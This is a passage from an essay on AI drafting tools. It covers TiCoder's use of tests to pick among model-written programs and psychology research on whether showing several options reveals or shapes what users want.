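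The main difference was that 93 per cent of participants used the questions when they were available, compared with 45 per cent for the program descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the usefulness of the questions at 5.4 and of Program Navigation at 4.2. Of the 13 people who looked at the descriptions, nine didn't report using the list of alternatives, so any reduction in errors probably didn't come mainly from choosing a better program there. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have looked at the screen longer and noticed more mistakes.

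More than 50 other people started the study but didn't finish it, so the ratings come from the more patient participants. Less patient users might have been even less willing to read descriptions of programs.

### Asking which result is right

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to programs written by language models. Its system, TiCoder, has a model write several programs and some *tests*, each consisting of an input and a proposed result. TiCoder shows the user one test at a time. The user answers that the proposed result is right, that it is wrong, or that the program doesn't need to handle that input. TiCoder then removes the programs that contradict the answer.

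To choose a test, TiCoder runs every remaining program on every test and calculates

score = smaller group / larger group

where one group consists of the programs that pass the test and the other of those that fail. Suppose eight programs remain. A test that four pass and four fail scores 1, and either answer leaves four programs. A test that only one program passes scores 1/7. If exactly one program is right and all are equally likely to be the one, this test leaves 6.25 programs on average. With even splits, three answers reduce eight programs to one.

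In one user study, 15 people each looked for a correct program among five supposedly written by GPT-3.5. Four were wrong programs that GPT-3.5 had written, and the fifth was a known solution. Each person did this three times, with a different short task and a different kind of help each time. In one condition, they saw all five programs immediately. In another, they first judged the proposed results of two tests. In the third, they saw only the inputs of the two tests and had to supply the results themselves.

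| | No tests | Judging results | Supplying results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time (seconds) | 328 | 284 | 254 |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Judging results more than doubled the rate of correct answers. The improvement from supplying results and the differences in time could both be due to chance. Both kinds of test significantly reduced the reported workload.

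A shorter list can't explain most of the improvement. People who answered both tests correctly still had three or four programs left, so guessing would have raised their success rate only from 20 per cent to between 25 and 33 per cent. The tests probably also helped people understand the task and gave them something to try on the remaining programs. Without tests, some people ran only the programs that looked right to them, and one person didn't run any.

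The study was small, though, and the researchers made sure the tests would catch one or two of the wrong programs. In everyday use, some tests would catch none. *Intent Formalization* (2026), an article about making AI-written code more reliable, still cites this experiment as evidence for TiCoder. It calls the participants professional developers, but nine of the 15 worked or studied at universities.

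### When the user gives the wrong answer

One of the tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed result accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. Recognising a right answer was evidently easier than producing one. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if TiCoder had proposed it.

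If a user answers a question wrongly, TiCoder discards every correct program. A secretary who is right 90 per cent of the time and answers three questions will keep a correct program only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential to let users skip questions. A tool could also move the contradicted programs down the list instead of deleting them, just as PicHunter never ruled out a target photograph because of one mistaken click.

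The researchers also tested TiCoder on two large collections of programming problems, using the reference solutions to answer its questions without error. In one collection, GPT-4's first program was correct for 67 per cent of the problems. TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct for 82 per cent after one question and 84 per cent after five. For 87 per cent of the problems, at least one of GPT-4's 100 programs was correct, so the first question gave about 70 per cent of the improvement possible from choosing among them.

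Some of this gain came from TiCoder's ranking of programs by how many of the model's own tests they pass, rather than from the user's answers. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, compares it with CodeT, which also ranks programs with tests but asks the user nothing. TiCoder overtook CodeT after one question on one collection and after two on the other. The user's answers helped, but the gain over automatic ranking measures their value more fairly than the gain over GPT-4's first attempt.

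Comparing results can't reveal an error that all the programs share. If every program fails on names with accents, they may all give the same wrong result, and TiCoder would have no disagreement to ask the user about. Testing results also doesn't show whether the code will be easy to change later.

These experiments used single functions a few lines long, while a coding agent may change many files to add a booking page to the club's website. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that their method may not work where users can't judge the tests. For a booking page, a tool could perform the same action in every attempt, such as cancelling a place on a full hike, and show what happens to the waiting list. The secretary could judge that, but not whether each attempt stores members' addresses safely.

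### When is the extra effort worth it?

Typing a critique makes sense if the user knows what is wrong and new options are slow to arrive. Suppose a tool takes 20 seconds to draw new logos and the secretary takes 10 seconds to type "no mountains". Typing is worth the time if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of saving a round. If new logos appeared in a second, she would do better to keep clicking. One sentence can also replace several picks when she has a clear idea of the whole logo, since it can supply all 8 bits in the earlier example at once. But people don't type readily. Users of APE, the system that asks about one attribute at a time, entered their own answer less than 5 per cent of the time, so it makes sense to offer common critiques as buttons and leave the text box for everything else.

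Editing is the better choice when the fault is small and the user can fix it without creating another. Users can usually do this with a letter, less often with a program, and rarely with a picture unless they can draw. Combining drafts requires parts that can be separated and a quick way to see them together. Paragraphs are easier to separate and reuse than parts of a logo, because an animal drawn in one style tends to look out of place inside a badge drawn in another.

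Tests are worthwhile when options are slow to read but their results are easy to judge. If the secretary takes a minute to check a program and 20 seconds to answer a question, a question that removes one program saves 40 seconds. The same question would waste her time if she were choosing between logos. It would also add little if she needed the program only once, for a list of 12 names she could check by eye. If the club will use the program every weekend, she can keep the tests she has approved and run them again whenever somebody changes it.

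## Do the options reveal what users want, or shape it?

When the hiking club's secretary clicks the goat, she may have already wanted a goat, or she may have started wanting one when she saw it. Psychologists have good evidence that people often form preferences while they choose.

### Two views of a preference

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that when options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes or surgical treatments, people build their preferences while they answer instead of reading them off a "master list" in their heads. The paper opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "They ain't nothing till I call them." The first two represent the view that a preference exists before anyone asks about it and that asking measures it, perhaps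 with some error. The third represents Slovic's view of these harder choices.

Some of his evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets. One gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price they would accept for each bet, they asked more for the second about 88 per cent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87 per cent put a higher price on the second.

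Naming a price seems to draw attention to how much a bet could win, because a price is also an amount of money. When the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money, these reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. After much effort, economists eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that someone choosing a draft of a letter doesn't face.

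Choosing has its own bias, because people give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important. Slovic describes a problem about two road safety programmes, in which 67 per cent of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4 per cent of their answers implied the same choice. Judging by her clicks, the secretary might seem to care far more about the logo's subject than its lettering, but she might seem to weigh them more evenly if asked how much of one she would give up for the other. Koyama and colleagues preferred picks to scores because people pick more consistently than they score, but that consistency doesn't make picks a more accurate measure of what people want.

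The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when the set of options changes. Suppose 100 users choose between two logos, a boot and a goat, and 50 pick each. The tool then adds a third logo. If everyone has a fixed ranking, anyone who picks the goat from three logos would also have picked it from two, so the goat can lose picks but can't gain any. The order of the logos and whether the user chooses today or next week shouldn't matter either, apart from random mistakes. If people build their preferences as they compare, the goat can gain picks because a different set brings different reasons to mind, and order and timing can also affect what they choose.

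Options can both reveal and shape what the same person wants from the same draft. The secretary knew the date of the hike before she saw any letter, and no set of drafts will change it. But she may never have thought about how warmly to address a landowner, so the drafts may shape her preference.

### What comparing adds

If people build preferences by comparing, a set of options might help them do it well. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, had 48 students and recent graduates try paper models of a touch screen for controlling a house's heating. The three designs had the same functions but different styles. Three groups of 12 tried one design each, and a fourth group of 12 tried all three. Everyone then answered 11 questions about each design they had tried, on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores.

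| Design | Seen alone | Seen with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines | 7.92 | 6.89 |

All three designs scored lower when people could compare them, although the fall for the drop-down lists could be due to chance. The dials ranked first among people who saw one design, while the lists ranked first among people who saw all three. The gaps between designs are too small to rely on, but they illustrate how showing a set could affect which design wins.

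In a sample of 24 recorded sessions, people made fewer than half as many positive comments about each design when they had seen the other two. Complaints about the timelines, the lowest-rated design, rose from 1.9 to 5.1 per person. But seeing three designs didn't lead people to make more substantial suggestions for improvement, which Tohidi and colleagues had expected.

They also report that three of the 12 people who saw all the designs rejected one outright, while none of the 36 who saw a single design did. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of the 12 had three designs to reject, so both groups had 36 chances to reject one. If three rejections fell at random among those 72 chances, all three would come from the group that saw all the designs about 12 per cent of the time.

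The higher scores for single designs may partly reflect politeness. Tohidi and colleagues think people hesitate to criticise a design when it is the only one they see, and feel freer when they see several and can tell that nobody has settled on one. A person using an AI tool alone has no designer to disappoint, so offering several options may do less to encourage criticism. The researchers also assume that the lower scores are better informed, and acknowledge that this would need further study.

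*Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010) measured results instead of opinions. Thirty-three people, none of them professional designers, each made five drafts and a final version of a banner advertisement for a student-run design magazine. They all had the same amount of time and feedback. Seventeen worked in series and got feedback after every draft. The other 16 worked in parallel, making three drafts before they got any feedback and two more before they got the rest.

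| | In parallel | In series |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per million showings | 445 | 398 |
| Average rating by seven judges (0–50) | 24.4 | 21.7 |
| Similarity of one person's advertisements (7-point scale) | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Gain in confidence (20-point scale) | 2.5 | 0.4 |

Dow and colleagues report all these differences as significant, but the difference in clicks is the least certain. After five days, the click rate for the parallel advertisements was 69 per cent higher than for the others, but by the end of the campaign the lead had shrunk to 12 per cent. That final lead was based on 296 clicks against 205, and a simple comparison of those totals wouldn't rule out chance.

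People who worked in series seem to have become attached to their first idea. One said they "pretty much stuck with the same idea", and eight of the 17 took the feedback as negative, while nobody in the parallel group did. But people whose drafts varied more didn't get more clicks or higher ratings, so variety may not be what made the parallel advertisements better. *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* (2022) also reports better results and wider exploration with parallel work. Its participants seemed largely unaware of these benefits, which suggests asking users whether several drafts helped them is a poor way to find out.

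Dow's participants made the alternatives themselves. Someone who has drawn three advertisements has had to decide what each one was for, and can connect the feedback to those decisions. A user who glances at four finished logos may skip that thinking. The experiment supports making several versions before judging any of them, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit remains when a model makes them.

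### How the rest of the set can move a pick

Comparison can also change a choice without teaching the user anything. Suppose people score logos from 0 to 10 for legibility and humour. The boot logo gets 8 for legibility and 4 for humour, and the goat logo gets 4 and 8. The table uses invented figures to show how adding a third logo might change which one people pick.

| Third logo | Boot | Goat | Third logo's share |
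|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | – |
| Clumsier goat (legibility 3, humour 7) | 41% | 57% | 2% |
| Plain initials (legibility 10, humour 1) | 56% | 29% | 15% |

The second row shows the *attraction effect*, in which an option becomes more popular next to one that it clearly beats. Hardly anyone wants the clumsier goat, but it makes the good goat look better. The third row shows the *compromise effect*, in which an option becomes more popular because it is in the middle. The boot was the sober choice until the plain initials were added, and now it looks like a sensible balance. If users' preferences were fixed, adding an option could not raise the share of either the goat or the boot above 50 per cent.

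Slovic offers an explanation that fits both effects. People look for reasons they can defend, and they may mentally rearrange a problem until one option seems to win. "It beats the other goat on both counts" and "it isn't extreme" are both easy reasons to find, but the secretary has no better evidence than before about whether the club's members want a joke on their caps.

AI tools can easily produce such decoys by accident. Near-copies of a logo usually split the picks it would have received alone, but a visibly worse second goat logo might lead more users to pick the first. A tool that treated the resulting clicks as evidence that users like humour would be partly measuring the effect of the worse drawing.

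It is less clear how often the attraction effect occurs with real drafts. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that it typically disappeared when people tasted a product or saw even one of its qualities in a photo instead of as a number. If so, the effect may be fairly unlikely when users choose between logos, but more likely when a coding tool lists the running time and number of passed tests for each attempt.

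The order of the options can affect which one people pick, even when the options are identical. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but when they were asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. A tool that recorded those picks as preferences between the stockings would have been wrong. In other settings, the first option may have the advantage. Buschek's email writers, for instance, may not have read to the bottom of the list. Shuffling the options evens this out across many users, but position can still affect the secretary's single pick.

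### Can the options narrow what people think of?

A set of options may affect what a user thinks of wanting, as well as which option they pick. For example, someone who has seen four animals may no longer think of a compass. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some experience of visual design to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar in 20 minutes. The written brief included an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people worked without help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney.

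The researchers measured fixation by counting how many of the example's 14 features reappeared in each sketch. Under their statistical model, a typical sketch had about 3.3 of these features without help, 4.6 with the image search and 4.9 with Midjourney. Fixation was clearly higher with either tool than with neither, but the small difference between the tools could be due to chance. The harm may therefore come from looking at pictures during the task, whether or not an AI made them.

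The measure also concerns copying from the example in the brief, not from Midjourney's pictures. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that some of the fixation arose while people were writing their prompts. Someone who describes the example to Midjourney will get four more pictures like it. The researchers add, based on their qualitative analysis, that people can shift their fixation from the example to the AI's pictures, which is closer to what a user of an image tool would face.

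According to the paper's summary, people with Midjourney also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than people without help. The evidence for fewer and less varied ideas is weak, since the estimates are compatible with no effect or even a small benefit. The estimated loss in originality was about 3 points on a 100-point scale. People with Midjourney may have had fewer ideas partly because looking at pictures left them less time to draw. The study used Midjourney's fourth version, in May 2023, and people drew their own sketches instead of picking a picture to keep.

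In another experiment, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Readers rated the stories as 5.4 per cent more novel than those written alone when writers could get one idea, and 8.1 per cent more novel when they could get up to five. But the stories written with access to AI ideas were more like each other than those written alone, even when writers could request five ideas.

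Each writer could reasonably be pleased with this result, since the higher ratings suggest that the ideas helped, and someone who writes one story doesn't care whether it resembles a stranger's. The loss appears only when the stories are compared. It would matter to the hiking club if the neighbouring clubs had used the same tool and all ended up with a goat. Offering more ideas from the same model can therefore help each person without making the group's work more varied.

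Users can also pick an option instead of making the effort to say something new. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2024) compared the records of two image generators. In January 2023, Pick-a-Pic users saw two pictures and clicked the one they preferred, and the site replaced the other with a new picture from the same prompt. In August 2022, users of Stable Diffusion's public chat channels had to submit a prompt for every picture. The researchers matched each of the 992 Pick-a-Pic users with a Stable Diffusion user who had been about equally active.

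Pick-a-Pic users wrote 8.7 different prompts on average, compared with 58 for Stable Diffusion users. Almost all Pick-a-Pic users changed the subject less than once in every five steps, while 63 per cent of Stable Diffusion users changed it at least half the time. Pick-a-Pic prompts were also shorter and stayed about the same length over time, while Stable Diffusion prompts grew longer. Torricelli and colleagues suggest that being able to choose by clicking may keep people from learning to write better prompts.

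However, much of the difference in exploration comes from what counts as a step. Every click on Pick-a-Pic counts as submitting the same prompt again. A user who clicks through eight pictures of a boot and then asks for a goat has changed the subject once in nine steps, even if the clicks took less time than writing one prompt. Torricelli and colleagues estimate that Pick-a-Pic users needed four to eight steps to move as far as Stable Diffusion users did in one. The two groups might look much more alike if exploration were measured per minute.

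The shorter prompts are harder to attribute to counting, but the two sites also attracted different people for different purposes. Pick-a-Pic encouraged visitors to judge pictures, so some may have come for that purpose. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't control for such differences. The records do show how a tool's design can confine its users. However often someone clicks on Pick-a-Pic, every new picture comes from the prompt they started with, so their picks can only reveal preferences among those pictures.

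### Learning what one wants

People's standards can change even when they judge outputs one at a time. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who tried a tool for checking a language model's outputs. The model extracted well-known names from tweets and described each in a sentence. The practitioners gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their ratings.

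Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two people at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said another, who was unsure what to do about hashtags.

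The study was small and had no comparison group, so we can't use it to estimate how common drift is, but it shows how hard drift is to interpret. The two people who relaxed their rule may have realised that it was too strict for the task, or they may have got used to the model's output and lowered their standards to match. The researchers doubt that people's criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to the outputs they saw.

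Suppose the secretary first wanted a sober badge, saw the four logos, and now wants the goat. The change is *learning* if seeing the goat made her notice something that matters to her, such as that the club's members don't take themselves seriously. It is *steering* if she wants the goat because it appeared beside a clumsier goat or on the right-hand side. In both cases she would sincerely say that she likes the goat.

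One way to test whether the options shape her choice is to reverse their order. If she picks the logo on the right again, she was probably responding to its position. Another is to remove the clumsier goat and ask again. But people also make random mistakes. A user who picks her preferred logo from a pair 70 per cent of the time will contradict herself in 42 per cent of repeats (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even without any steering.

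A toolmaker can avoid this problem by showing different sets to different groups. It would need roughly 800 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 57 per cent, like the goat's in the table. A popular image generator easily has enough users for this, but a single user can't use the method to find out whether the options shaped her own choice.

Asking again after a delay seems more promising, since the effect of a neighbouring option should fade once the user no longer sees it. If the secretary still wants the goat a week later, when the clumsier one is no longer in the set, she probably didn't choose it because of the comparison. But she might stand by her choice just because she made it. One practitioner in *Who Validates the Validators?* twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A steered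 preference can also become a real one, so she may love the goat after a year of wearing the cap, whatever first made her click it.

A preference can also fail these tests because the user has learned something. If the second set shows the logos stitched on a cap, and she switches from the goat to the boot because the goat is illegible, her preference has changed with the set, but she has learned something important. A better sign of learning may be that the preference carries over to new options. If she learned from the goat that she wants humour, she should prefer the funny logos in a set without goats, and be able to reject a dull one before anyone draws it.

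A toolmaker could measure the overall effect of the first set by showing half of its users animals and the other half landscapes, then letting both groups ask for anything. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second end up with an animal. The first set then decided the outcome for at least 30 per cent of users. This wouldn't show which group was better off, but the toolmaker could later ask people to choose between their own result and one from the other group, shown in random order. None of the experiments above did this, so they provide evidence that sets influence people, but not of how much of that influence is harmful.

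### A single draft steers too

A tool that shows one draft and lets the user ask for changes also influences her, and gives her nothing to compare the draft with. If the first logo is a mountain badge, the secretary may spend five rounds adjusting it without seeing any other kind of logo. Tohidi's participants scored designs higher when they saw only one. Dow's participants were more likely to repeat themselves when they worked on one draft at a time. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, even access to one AI idea made people's stories more alike.

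A set of options at least shows that the tool could have done something else, provided the options really differ. Four mountain badges may be worse than one in this respect, because they can give the user the impression that she has seen the full range. A large and varied set, however, can make choosing a burden.

Slovic quotes advice he and two colleagues gave to designers of surveys on the value of clean air or wetlands. If people construct these values while answering, the designers should work "not as archaeologists" but "as architects", helping respondents build a value they can defend. A drafting tool that followed this advice would offer contrasting options, avoid accidental decoys and help the user see what she would give up with each. Its maker would also have to admit having some influence over what she ends up wanting.

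Asking users what they want before showing them anything influences them least. In Wadinambiarachchi's experiment, the people who worked without pictures copied the example least. A tool could ask the secretary for one line about what the logo is for and keep it next to the options. If she writes "our members are mostly retired and a bit formal" and then clicks the goat, the tool can point out the mismatch. She may say that the goat changed her mind, or that she had forgotten about the members.
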